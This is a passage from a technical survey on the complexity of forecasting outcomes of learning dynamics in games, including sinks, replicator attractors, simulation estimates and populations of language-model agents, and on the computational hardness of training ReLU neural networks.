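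That criterion shows when an estimate has stopped changing but not whether it is right, since the final average is itself an estimate. It also assumes the noisy dynamic. The experiments are good evidence that a forecaster can estimate the odds for moderately large random games under this dynamic. They don't establish that the same odds hold for other learning rules, or that the odds would be as easy to estimate for games from real markets.

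### When the payoffs come from a short rule

The methods above are fast relative to the size of the payoff table. A succinct description of a game can be far shorter than the table, so an algorithm that visits every combination of actions can take time exponential in the description's length.

Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2008 that this difficulty is unavoidable in some families of games, unless P = PSPACE. They considered the question of whether a given combination belongs to a sink. It is PSPACE-hard in graphical games, where each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, and in a game based on the way internet networks choose routes. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, proved that the question is PSPACE-complete in several other families:

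- congestion games in which players add different amounts to the traffic, or in which the same traffic delays different players differently;
- markets in which agents on one side compete for partners on the other;
- valid-utility games, a family that includes some auctions and facility-location problems;
- anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many others take each action but not on who they are.

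Deciding whether a game has any sink other than a pure equilibrium is also PSPACE-complete in all these families. If it has one, players who keep improving their own payoffs may never settle on fixed actions.

The proof for congestion games constructs a game whose players simulate a computer. One player's action represents the computer's internal state, another's represents the position of its reading head, and one player for each memory cell represents the symbol stored there. Other players act as a clock and controls, with payoffs that make the players' improving moves carry out the computer's steps in the right order. With 100 cells, each holding a 0 or 1, the memory alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, but the game's description remains short.

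Mirrokni and Skopalik first modify the machine so that it stops only if the original computation would reject its input. If the original would accept, or takes too long, the new machine wipes its memory and starts again. The players' starting combination belongs to a sink if the machine keeps restarting, because each restart brings them back to it, but not if the machine stops, because they then never return. Deciding whether the combination lies in a sink therefore requires knowing the result of the original computation, which may take exponentially many steps even though it uses little memory.

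Some succinct games avoid this hardness. In the earlier example of 30 identical drivers on two roads, every switch that shortens a driver's delay lowers one shared quantity, so improving moves can't lead back to an earlier combination. If there are no ties, a combination is in a sink exactly when no driver can gain by switching, which takes 30 comparisons to check. In anonymous games, finding one place to stop can be much easier than analysing where play leads. Mirrokni and Skopalik note that a polynomial-time method finds approximate pure equilibria in these games, yet the question about sinks is PSPACE-complete.

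They also conclude that it is hard even to approximate the probability that a long random walk of best responses reaches a given combination, because any approximation would have to distinguish zero from a positive number. That holds for approximations with a bounded relative error, but an estimate to within one percentage point wouldn't have to distinguish zero from a tiny positive probability. A rough forecast of common outcomes could therefore still be possible if play settles quickly enough to simulate.

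Most real systems with many participants are succinct games. Their payoff tables would be too large to write out, so they have to be described by something shorter, such as the rules of an auction, a road network with its delays, or a simulator. Hakim and colleagues note that the hardness extends to games played in turns and games with private information. These are worst-case results, so a particular auction or road network may still be easy, but the near-linear algorithm helps only if someone can first reduce the game to a table of manageable size.

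### Two conjectures about explicit games

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, for the replicator dynamic, both main parts of an explicit game's landscape can be computed in polynomial time. One algorithm would describe all the game's attractors, and another would identify the attractor that play approaches from a given mixed starting point.

The theorem on weak local sources supports the first conjecture for two players, because only the sinks with such sources remain to be analysed. Much less is known about games with three or more players, and Biggar and Papadimitriou think the response graph will have to be replaced by something more general. Biggar and colleagues regard the algorithm of Hakim and colleagues as solving an approximate version of the second conjecture. That approximation can be loose. In the coordination game, the random walk gives 33% for an outcome that the replicator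 dynamic reaches from only about 3% of nearby starts.

The second conjecture is compatible with the result that no algorithm can always tell whether replicator play will enter a given region, because it can be easy to identify the attractor even when the path is hard to predict. If a game's whole response graph is one sink, its only attractor is the entire space of strategies, because an attractor contains all the mixed states built from its sink. An algorithm could then give the right answer for every starting point after searching the graph once, even if play inside the attractor simulates a computer.

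If a game has several attractors, simulation can identify which one a start leads to, provided it leads to one. Each attractor has a surrounding region that play cannot leave and from which play always approaches the attractor. Given such regions, a computer could simulate the path with increasing precision until the path entered one of them. Undecidability could therefore affect only starts that lead to no attractor, such as those on the border between two basins. The conjecture doesn't say what the algorithm should return for these starts.

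Long computations pose a more serious threat to the conjecture. Suppose there were a single game in which play could simulate any program and then approach one attractor if the program output yes and another if it output no. If the starting points were quick to write down, an algorithm of the kind conjectured would find the output of every such program in polynomial time, however long the program took. That is impossible because P is known to differ from EXP, so such a game would refute the conjecture without any unproved assumption. The Turing-machine game of Andrade and colleagues isn't shown to be such a game, because their proof doesn't place different outputs in different basins.

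The table sets out what the proofs establish about each question.

| Question | Description of the game | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is one Nash equilibrium? | Payoff table | PPAD-complete for two players |
| What are the sinks? | Payoff table | Near-linear time |
| How likely is the payoff-weighted walk to reach each sink from a pure start? | Payoff table | Polynomial time |
| Is a given cycle of play stable? | Payoff table | Time polynomial in the game's size and the cycle's length |
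| What are the replicator dynamic's attractors? | Payoff table | Open, conjectured polynomial |
| Which attractor does a given start lead to? | Payoff table | Open, conjectured polynomial |
| Will replicator play enter a given region? | Payoff table, with exact probabilities | Undecidable |
| Is a given combination in a sink? | Short rule | PSPACE-complete in several families |

The hardness proofs for explicit games cover equilibria and the detailed course of play, but not the attractors or basins of the replicator dynamic. The proofs for succinct games cover sinks. A sink need not be an attractor, so extending these hardness results to the replicator dynamic's attractors would require a separate proof.

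## Estimating outcomes in games too large to solve

A forecaster who can't compute a game's basins can estimate them by choosing a learning dynamic, simulating it from many starting points, and recording where each run ends.

### Simulation from many starts

When a game has only a few strategies, the starting points can form a regular grid. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a grid for a large population that meets in random groups of five. Contributors each pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by 2.3 and shared equally among the whole group. Free-riders pay nothing, and each one raises the risk of a disaster that costs every member 4. Protectors contribute to the pot and pay another 0.4 for protection, which covers the whole group against the disaster but works only if at least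 two members pay for it.

When working protection removes 90% of the risk, the replicator dynamic has three attractors: everyone contributes, everyone free-rides, or the population divides almost equally between free-riders and protectors. Li and colleagues started the dynamic from 45,451 evenly spaced mixtures, and 45,450 of them led to one of these attractors. The exception was a population of only protectors, which never moved because it is an unstable equilibrium. Halving the time step or running the simulation for longer did not change any of the other results.

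That number of points corresponds to shares in steps of 1/300. At that spacing, six strategies would already require

(305 choose 5) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰

starting points, or about eight months of work at a thousand runs per second.

A grid also describes the game at only one setting of its parameters. The mixture of free-riders and protectors is an attractor only if protection removes more than about 53% of the risk. When the disaster costs 6 instead of 4, Li and colleagues found a stable mixture if protection removes between 31.75% and 32.25% of the risk, none just above that range, and one again from 59.25%. Anyone who varied the effectiveness of protection in steps of five percentage points would miss the first range.

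Random starting points avoid the explosion in the size of the grid. If a share p of all starts leads to some outcome, the share observed in N independent runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The number of strategies doesn't appear in this formula. For an outcome with probability one half, 10,000 runs give a standard error of half a percentage point, whether the game has three strategies or three thousand. Each run does take longer in the larger game.

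Rare outcomes are much harder to estimate. If an outcome has probability 10⁻⁴, the probability that 10,000 runs all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about a million to estimate its probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. In general, if an outcome never occurs in N runs, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. This is a serious limitation if the rare outcome is a market collapse.

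Outcomes are easier to estimate when their number is known in advance. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a population whose members meet in pairs and play many rounds. In their main example, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A strategy is a fixed sequence of moves, the last of which repeats forever. If the partners' moves ever differ, both restart their sequences. Cooperation can survive if the sequence opens with a few rounds of mutual defection, because a player who later defects against a cooperating partner has to go through those rounds again.

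There are 128 strategies with sequences of seven moves, and Russell and colleagues estimated basin sizes from 100,000 random starts. They also derived an exact formula for the number of stable sequences when players care almost as much about the future as about the present. With the payoffs above, the stable sequences are the one with defection in every round and those with defection in the first two rounds and cooperation in the last. The four moves in between can be anything, so there are 2⁴ + 1 = 17 stable sequences, a count that can be used to check whether a simulation found them all.

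Such misses are likely even with 100,000 runs. Russell and colleagues report that the basin sizes resemble a geometric distribution, in which each basin is a fixed fraction of the size of the next larger one. If that fraction were one half, the smallest of the 17 basins would contain about one in 131,000 starting points, and 100,000 runs would have a 47% chance of missing it.

Sequences that open with a long period of defection have the largest basins. As sequences get longer, fewer starting populations lead to the most profitable stable sequence, which begins cooperating in the third round. But these results depend on drawing the starting populations uniformly at random. With 128 strategies, a population drawn this way is nearly always a fairly even mixture. Its most common strategy has a share of about 4% on average, and the probability that any strategy has more than half is below 10⁻³⁶.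 The simulation therefore gives no evidence about populations where most people already follow one convention. If nearly everyone starts with the same stable sequence, that sequence will prevail, however small its basin.

### Certificates for part of a basin

A proof can sometimes show where a start leads without following the path. Russell and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the basin of permanent defection in this way. They compare permanent defection with the sequence that defects until the last move and then cooperates. The two sequences earn the same payoff against every other sequence, so the ratio of their shares depends only on how they do against each other. If permanent defection starts with less than ten times the share of the other sequence, the ratio falls and permanent defection can't take over. In a uniformly random start, the ratio exceeds ten with probability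 1/11, so the basin contains at most about 9% of starts.

Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives a test that can prove that a start does lead to a chosen equilibrium. The equilibrium must be pure, and each player must lose by leaving it alone. The two-player coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1 shows how the test works. Let X be the logarithm of the odds that player 1 chooses A over B, and let Y be the same for player 2. Under the replicator dynamic, each player's log-odds change at a rate equal to A's payoff advantage, which depends on the other player:

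X′ = F(Y),  Y′ = F(X),  where F(y) = (2 − e⁻ʸ)/(1 + e⁻ʸ).

F is zero at −ln 2, where the other player chooses A with probability one third. Hirota's score, E, is the sum of the integrals of |F| from −ln 2 to X and from −ln 2 to Y. Each integral is positive if its upper limit, a player's log-odds, is above −ln 2 and negative if it is below.

When player 1 is below the threshold and player 2 is above it, player 1 moves towards A and player 2 moves away from A. The changes in the two integrals cancel, so E stays constant. If E is positive, player 1 crosses the threshold before player 2 falls back to it, and from then on both move towards A. The test is exact in this game, because E is positive throughout the basin of A and negative throughout the basin of B, and the line E = 0 is the border that Panageas and Piliouras calculated.

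With more than two actions, each player has separate odds for the target action against each alternative. Hirota uses each player's lowest odds, and replaces F with the smallest payoff advantage the target could have given the other player's lowest odds. A positive score still guarantees that play reaches the target, but a negative score no longer shows that it won't.

Hirota's example adds a fourth action to rock–paper–scissors. Both players get 2 if they both choose it, and both get 0 if only one does. Suppose the first player chooses it with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.96. The fourth action then earns the second player less than any of the other three, so the second player begins to choose it less often. But with Hirota's values for the remaining probabilities, the score is about 1.18, which proves that both players will eventually settle on the fourth action. The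 second player's probability starts so far above the threshold that the first player's has time to rise.

To see how much of a basin the test can cover, Hirota generated 100 random games for each number of actions from two to six. Every game had at least one suitable equilibrium, and the target was chosen at random from these. Hirota then compared the test with simulations from 2,000 random starts per game.

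| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Starts with a positive score | Positive score under at least one of 16 variants | Starts still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 30.2% |

The 16 variants give different weights to the alternative actions. Each variant is valid by itself, so a positive score under any of them is a proof. Even with all 16, the test covers only about a fifth of the basin for four actions and about 1% for six, so it is nearly useless on its own for games of realistic size.

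The test is more useful in combination with simulation. The score eventually becomes positive on every path that leads to the target, so a forecaster can stop the simulation at that point. In games with four to six actions, the 16 variants took about 40% as long as a simpler test to give an answer, at the median. In the games with three actions, the combination also settled 784 starts that had a positive score but that the simulation hadn't resolved by its time limit. A rigorous proof would also need guaranteed bounds on the simulation's numerical errors.

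Other guarantees cover a whole market instead of a single starting point. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys ways to prove that automated sellers and bidders will reach an equilibrium, mainly with height functions. It highlights potential games and games in which a player who raises their choice makes it more profitable for the others to raise theirs, as often happens when competing shops set prices. Learning algorithms are known to converge in both kinds of game.

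Bichler and colleagues also describe an obstacle to using these proofs. A seller on an online platform usually sees only the profit from the price it charged, not what other prices would have earned. Hirota's test assumes players can compare all their actions, and Hirota doesn't analyze learners who see only the payoff of the action they took. A market's rules might therefore satisfy a theorem's conditions while its sellers use algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover.

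### Averages over random games

A forecaster who doesn't know a game's payoffs can ask what usually happens in games of that type. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer did this in 2013 for games with two players and many actions each. They drew the payoffs at random, kept them fixed, and let the players learn. Depending on a few parameters, play reached the same fixed point from every start, reached one of many fixed points, or never settled.

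Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, analyse the opposite case, with many players who have two actions each. (The name comes from a model of magnets with the same mathematics.) Each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player and must use the same action in all of them. Let mᵢ be the probability that player i takes the first action minus the probability of the second, so that mᵢ = 0 means choosing by the flip of a fair coin. The learning dynamic is

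mᵢ′ = (1 − mᵢ²) · (∑ Aᵢⱼ mⱼ − λ ln[(1 + mᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ)]),

where the sum runs over all the other players j. The number Aᵢⱼ is what player i gains by matching player j, and it is negative if i would rather differ. The last term represents forgetting, which pulls the player back towards the coin flip. Its strength, λ, is the rate at which the player forgets past payoffs divided by how strongly the player favours the action with the better record.

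Two other numbers describe the payoffs. The first, σ, measures the typical size of a player's total incentives. The second, Γ, is the correlation between Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ. It is 1 if each pair of players agrees on whether to match, and −1 if one wants to match whenever the other wants to differ, as in matching pennies.

A short calculation shows when everyone flipping coins is stable. When all the mᵢ are small, the forgetting term is close to −2λmᵢ. If the number of players is large, the fastest-growing pattern of small deviations would grow at the rate (1 + Γ)σ without forgetting. Forgetting therefore wins if

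λ > (1 + Γ)σ/2.

For σ = 1 and Γ = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In simulations of one such game with 100 players, Chan and Galla found that play converged to coin flips at λ = 0.3 and kept fluctuating at λ = 0.1.

Below the threshold, the outcome depends mostly on Γ. If the players' interests tend to agree, there are many fixed points, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. If their interests tend to conflict, play usually fluctuates indefinitely. Chan and Galla checked this with 20 random games at each setting and 40 starting points per game. Nearly all the games above the threshold had a single fixed point, but near the boundaries, games with the same parameters behaved differently.

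A single fixed point is not necessarily a good outcome, because players in this model reach it by forgetting so quickly that they never learn to favour either action. Chan and Galla also consider games where each player has a built-in preference for one action. The fixed point then moves away from choosing each action with equal probability, and play becomes stable at lower rates of forgetting because players with strong preferences hardly react to the others.

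The effect of adding players depends on who interacts with whom. The finding of Sanders and colleagues that more players make convergence rarer comes from games where everyone affects everyone else. Chan and Galla's formula suggests why this matters. If each opponent adds incentives of a fixed typical size, σ grows with the square root of the number of opponents, and the rate of forgetting needed for stability grows with it. With 100 opponents, it is ten times the rate that the formula gives for one. (Chan and Galla shrink the payoffs as they add players, which hides this effect.)

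In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) studied a form of Q-learning in which each agent plays only against its neighbours in a network, and all agents have the same number of neighbours. They found that stability depends on the number of neighbours and not on the total number of agents, so any number of agents could be added without making chaos more likely, as long as the number of neighbours per agent stays the same. Their theory is exact only for games with very many actions, but they report that experiments with smaller games agree with it.

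These results would be useful for forecasting if real games resembled random ones. The usual argument for drawing payoffs from a normal distribution is that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond their average, spread and correlation. That makes it a sensible default for someone who knows only those three things, but a forecaster of a particular market usually also knows its rules, which create patterns that random payoffs almost never have. In a two-bidder auction with 100 possible bids, for example, each bidder's payoff table has 10,000 entries. Random sampling would draw each entry separately, even though they all follow from the auction's rules and the value that the bidder places on the prize.

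Such patterns can reverse the forecast. The earlier game with 30 identical drivers on two roads always settles if drivers switch one at a time to shorten their own delays. A forecaster who knew only that many players were competing for road space would have guessed that play would fluctuate. Even a modest change to the random distribution, such as the built-in preferences in Chan and Galla's model, moves the boundaries. Hussain and Belardinelli call the influence of the payoff matrices on learning an open question.

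The averages are more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting a particular game. For instance, they give a reason to expect that agents with fewer direct competitors will be more stable. Even where the random model fits, it predicts only the type of behaviour. If it predicts many fixed points, one still has to simulate the actual game to find out which of them is likely.

### Reduced models of a large game

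The replicator dynamic simplifies learning by following average payoffs, while a real algorithm samples actions, tries some at random, and updates from a few noisy results. *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) argues that these averaged models explain general patterns, such as why play cycles in rock–paper–scissors, but can mispredict individual runs. It proposes treating the learners and their environment as one noisy system and measuring its stability from the training runs.

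In Hirota's example, the replicator dynamic always leads from the chosen start to the fourth action. Hirota also simulated players who learn in discrete steps from the actions their opponents happen to take, with 4,000 runs for each step size. With a step size of 1, 94.5% of runs came close to the predicted outcome within the time allowed. This rose to 98.3% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.2, and every run succeeded at 0.1 or below. The replicator dynamic is therefore accurate for slow learners but overstates how often fast learners reach the predicted outcome.

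Another way to simplify a game is to split it into a part that settles and a part that circulates. Letcher and colleagues do this for games with continuous choices, and payoff tables have a similar decomposition into a *potential* part and a *harmonic* part. With two players and two actions each, the calculation uses the gain to the player who switches at each step of the cycle from AA to BA, BB, AB and back to AA. In a potential game the four gains add up to zero. Otherwise, a quarter of their sum at each step is the harmonic part, and the rest is the potential part.

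Suppose the gains are −3.5, −0.5, −2.5 and 0.5. They add up to −6, so the harmonic part is −1.5 at each step. Subtracting it leaves −2, 1, −1 and 2, which are the gains in the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1. The original game is therefore that coordination game plus a version of matching pennies.

Dropping the harmonic part leaves a potential game, which is much easier to analyse, but here it gives the wrong forecast. In the remaining coordination game, about 26% of uniform starts lead to BB. In the full game, the second player always earns more from A, and the first player then does better with A too, so every start in which both players use both actions leads to AA. The simplified forecast therefore gives about a 26% chance to BB, which cannot be reached from these starts. If the harmonic part had been smaller than 1, the amount that a player loses by leaving BB in the coordination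 game, the simplification would have found the right attractors, but their basins could still have been wrong.

This decomposition requires the full payoff table, which is unavailable for large games. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* replaces it with a smaller table built by simulation. The analyst picks a limited number of strategies, such as ten bidding programs, simulates every combination many times, and enters the average payoffs in the table. The resulting game is small enough for the methods described earlier, including the search for sinks.

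The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of players. If the players are interchangeable, ten strategies give 55 combinations for two players but 92,378 for ten players. Each estimated payoff also has a sampling error. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, it may take 20,000 runs per combination to detect a difference of 0.01 between two strategies. A smaller sample could reverse an arrow in the response graph, creating or removing a sink.

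*α-Rank* is one method for turning such a table into a forecast. It replaces each player with a population of m individuals. Occasionally one individual tries a different strategy, which either spreads through that population or dies out. A strategy that earns more is more likely to spread, and the parameter α determines how strongly payoffs affect that likelihood. The method ranks combinations of strategies by the share of time the populations spend at each in the long run.

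In the coordination game, the populations spend e^((m−1)α) times as long at AA as at BB. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, they spend more than 99% of the time at AA, yet the replicator dynamic leads to AA from only 74% of starting points chosen uniformly at random. The figures differ because *α-Rank* gives the share of time over a period long enough for rare experiments to move the populations from BB to AA, while the size of the basin gives the chance of settling at AA first. A forecaster who read 99% as the chance that a new market will settle on A would be far too confident. The move from BB to AA can take a very long time, and the 99% figure depends on α, which the analyst has to choose.

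The analyst's choice of strategies can cause a larger error. A method called *policy-space response oracles* reduces this problem by adding strategies automatically. It solves the small game, trains a new strategy to do well against the solution, adds that strategy to the table, and repeats. In rock–paper–scissors, if the table contains only rock, the method adds paper. The solution is then always to play paper, and an analyst who stopped there would forecast that everyone plays paper. The next round adds scissors, and only then does the table give the right equilibrium, with each action played a third of the time.

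In a large game, nobody can be sure that the list of strategies is complete. The training step may miss a better strategy. This method may also find strategies in a different order than real competitors do, so even a complete table doesn't determine where those competitors will settle.

### Populations of language-model agents

The same procedure can be applied to agents that run on language models. A strategy would be a particular model with particular instructions and tools. Three models with four sets of instructions make 12 strategies, and groups of five interchangeable agents can combine them in 4,368 ways. At 100 runs per combination, filling the table would take 436,800 runs, which is expensive but possible for short tasks.

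It is less clear which learning dynamic to use with the table. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so behaviour changes in two other ways. First, users replace agents that do badly with copies of those that do well, and the replicator dynamic is a reasonable model of this process. Second, an agent reacts to what it has read and written so far, so its state includes its whole transcript, which no short list of probabilities can represent.

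Copies of a model may also make the same choice at the same time, whereas players using mixed strategies are assumed to choose independently. Suppose that 30 agents each choose one of two roads with probability one half. If they choose independently, more than 20 take the same road only about 4% of the time. If they are copies that react identically to the same traffic report, all 30 take the same road every time. Testing one agent at a time would give a probability of one half in both cases. The analyst therefore has to run the agents together, in groups as large as the budget allows, and check whether their choices are correlated.

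To test any of these forecasts fairly, one would fix the predicted odds in advance and then run the full population repeatedly. If the forecast gives an outcome a 70% chance, the observed frequency over 100 runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to reject the forecast if the true probability is 50%, but usually not if it is 65%. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that large populations settle on each outcome as often as small groups do. Otherwise, the table and the learning dynamic add no predictive value beyond a few direct trials.

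## Finding the lowest loss of a neural network

When a network trains by gradient descent with small enough steps, its loss already serves as a height function. Even with this function, finding the network's lowest loss is hard in the worst case.

A network consists of *neurons* in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called its *bias*, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. The *ReLU*, a very common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden. A network with k hidden ReLUs and one output computes

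f(x) = a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + aₖ[wₖ·x + bₖ]₊,

where [z]₊ is the larger of z and 0. Researchers call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights.

Complexity theorists study training as a yes-or-no question. Given an architecture, a list of data points with target outputs, and a threshold, do any weights and biases bring the total error down to the threshold? Finding the best weights and biases is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who had them could compare their total error with the threshold.

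### From three neurons to two dimensions

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron can classify a given list of examples correctly. Each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. A single neuron of this kind is easy to train, because linear programming finds a plane that separates the two classes if there is one. With two hidden neurons, training also requires choosing which examples each plane should cut off, and there can be exponentially many ways to do that. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that Blum and Rivest's result is about the worst case.

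Fitting data exactly becomes similarly harder when a network has more than one ReLU. A single ReLU with output weight 1 fits the data exactly if w·x + b equals the target wherever the target is positive and is at most 0 wherever the target is 0. Linear programming can handle both conditions. Froese and Hertrich (2023) report in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that exact fitting is NP-hard for any fixed number of ReLUs above one. Even a single ReLU is NP-hard to train when no exact fit exists.

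Those proofs require data with many input dimensions. Froese and Hertrich prove that two dimensions are enough for hardness if the number of neurons can grow. They start from an NP-complete problem in which each clause contains three variables, and the task is to make exactly one variable in each clause true.

Their building block is a flat-topped ridge, which they call a levee. This function of two inputs equals 1 along a straight strip, slopes down to 0 on both sides, and is 0 everywhere else. Its slope changes along four parallel lines, each of which requires one ReLU. Any function that has only four such lines and fits a certain group of just over 30 data points must be a levee in one of a few permitted directions.

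Each clause gets a levee that can run in three directions, one for each variable the clause could pick as its true one. Each variable gets a levee that can run in two directions, one for true and one for false. For every variable in every clause, the construction adds a data point with target 1 where the levee for "this clause picks this variable" would cross the levee for "this variable is false". The output at that point would be 2 with both levees and 0 with neither, so fitting the point requires exactly one of them. The clause therefore picks the variable exactly when the variable is true. With m clauses and n variables, a network with 4(m + n) hidden neurons can fit all the data with zero error if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

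The lowest error in a solvable case is zero, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the lowest one. Froese and Hertrich leave open how the numbers of dimensions and neurons affect the difficulty of getting within a fixed amount of the lowest error.

They cite an algorithm by Raman Arora and colleagues as the best exact method for this kind of network. With n data points in d dimensions and k ReLUs, it takes about 2ᵏ·n^(dk) steps, ignoring smaller factors. For 1,000 points in two dimensions and ten ReLUs, that is about 10⁶³ steps. The running time is still polynomial in the amount of data if the size of the network is fixed. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to fixed-size networks with several hidden layers and outputs, if each hidden neuron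 feeds only one other neuron. It describes the general case of fixed-size ReLU networks as a prominent open question.

### Weights as unknowns in equations

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, prove that the general training problem is as hard as solving any system of polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers. They start from systems whose equations all have the form x + y = z or x·y = 1, because solving these is already ∃ℝ-complete. Weights represent the unknowns, and each data point imposes an equation on them.

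Their network has one hidden layer and uses the identity as its activation function, so each neuron outputs its weighted sum. When the biases are zero, each path from an input of 1 to the output contributes the product of its two weights. Setting some of a data point's inputs to 1 and the rest to 0 therefore determines which paths contribute.

Two data points can force the product of two weights, x·y, to equal 1. The first has a target of 1 and switches on only one route, with weights y and z, where z is in the second layer. The network fits this point exactly only if y·z = 1. The second has a target of 0 and switches on two routes that contribute x and −z, so fitting it exactly makes z equal to the first-layer weight x.

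Similar data points create weights equal to −x, 1/x and −1/x for every unknown x. Another data point enforces x + y = z by activating three paths that contribute x, y and −z to an output whose target is 0.

Some routes need a weight of exactly 1 or −1, but the problem doesn't allow weights to be set directly. Doubling all the weights into a hidden neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so one can rescale each hidden neuron until a chosen weight is 1 and use extra data points to fix the others. The resulting network fits the data exactly if and only if the original equations have a solution.

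The solution may require irrational weights. For example, y + y = x and x·y = 1 give 2y² = 1, so y is 1/√2 or −1/√2, and no network with rational weights can fit the corresponding data exactly.

The main weakness of this proof is its specially chosen architecture, which leaves out many connections. A fully connected network with identity activation computes a linear map of limited rank, and Brand and colleagues explain that a standard form of regression finds the best such map efficiently.

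### Why a second output matters

In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) prove that training is ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected two-layer ReLU networks with just two inputs and two outputs. With one output, the same problem is in NP.

The difference comes from how many weights leave each hidden neuron. With one output, each neuron has a single outgoing weight, which rescaling can turn into 1 or −1. Once these signs and the data points that activate each neuron are fixed, the network's output at every data point is a sum of terms ±(w·x + b), which is linear in the unknown weights. The conditions for each neuron to be active or inactive at the chosen points are also linear. Linear programming can therefore find weights that fit the data exactly, or show that none exist for that choice of signs and active points. A list of the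 signs and active points is short and quick to check, so the problem is in NP. Arora's algorithm takes exponential time because it tries all such lists.

With two outputs, each hidden neuron has two outgoing weights. Rescaling can set one of them to 1 or −1, but the other remains unknown, and the second output multiplies it by the unknown incoming weights. The equations therefore still contain products of unknowns, even with the signs and active points fixed.

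Bertschinger and colleagues use slopes of the network's function as the unknowns, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A simplified example with one input shows how a shared neuron can create a product. Let a neuron be inactive up to position b and active beyond it. Both outputs use this neuron, so both start rising from 0 at b, but their slopes, s and t, can differ. If the first output must be 1 at position 1 and the second must be 1 at position 2, then

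s = 1/(1 − b) and t = 1/(2 − b), so (s + 1)(1 − t) = 1.

In the full proof, data points force five neurons into a shape where the two outputs share three of their bends, which produces the equation x·y = 1. Sums are easier to encode because each unknown corresponds to a strip in the plane of inputs, and a data point where several strips cross fixes the sum of their contributions.

### Weights with a limited number of digits

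Computers store weights with limited precision, so they can't hold the exact solutions that make the problem harder than NP. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study training when the total number of bits in the weights can grow only polynomially with the length of the problem. Under this limit, training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete, so the problem is still hard in the worst case but no longer ∃R-complete.

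The choice of activation function matters more under this limit. If neurons can square their inputs, each layer can double the number of digits, as in the earlier chain of squarings. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training deep networks with such activations is #P-hard, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-complete. The proof uses an unusual loss function that depends on a single digit of a huge number. If each neuron instead rounds its output to a modest number of bits, computing the loss and its slopes takes only polynomial time, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training steps are hard.

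### Networks with neurons to spare

Practitioners routinely train networks to almost zero error despite these proofs. The main explanation is that a network with at least as many hidden neurons as data points can fit any data set in which equal inputs have equal targets.

A simple procedure finds suitable weights. It picks a direction along which all the data points have different positions and numbers them from 1 to n along it. It makes the first neuron become active just before point 1, the second at point 1, the third at point 2, and so on, so neuron k outputs zero on every point before point k. It then sets the first outgoing weight to fit point 1, the second to fit point 2 without changing the output at point 1, and so on up to n. This takes about n² steps.

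The hardness proofs therefore depend on the network having fewer neurons than data points. Froese and Hertrich's construction has between eight and ten data points for every hidden neuron, and an exact fit uses every neuron. With enough extra neurons, the same data would be easy to fit, and fitting it would not help solve the puzzle. The theorem still holds because the problem specifies the number of neurons, but a practitioner can usually choose a larger network. Finding the smallest network that fits the data may still be hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

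*A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2022) cites proofs that ordinary gradient descent reaches a global minimum in polynomial time if the network is wide enough. These proofs explain only part of what happens in practice. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, point out that when the width approaches infinity in one common type of analysis, the hidden neurons hardly move from their initial values, so they don't learn useful features.

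The objection also doesn't apply to every network. A language model trains on far more words than it has neurons, and its loss can't reach zero because the same opening words continue in different ways in different texts. A low loss in such a model doesn't show that training has found the lowest possible loss.

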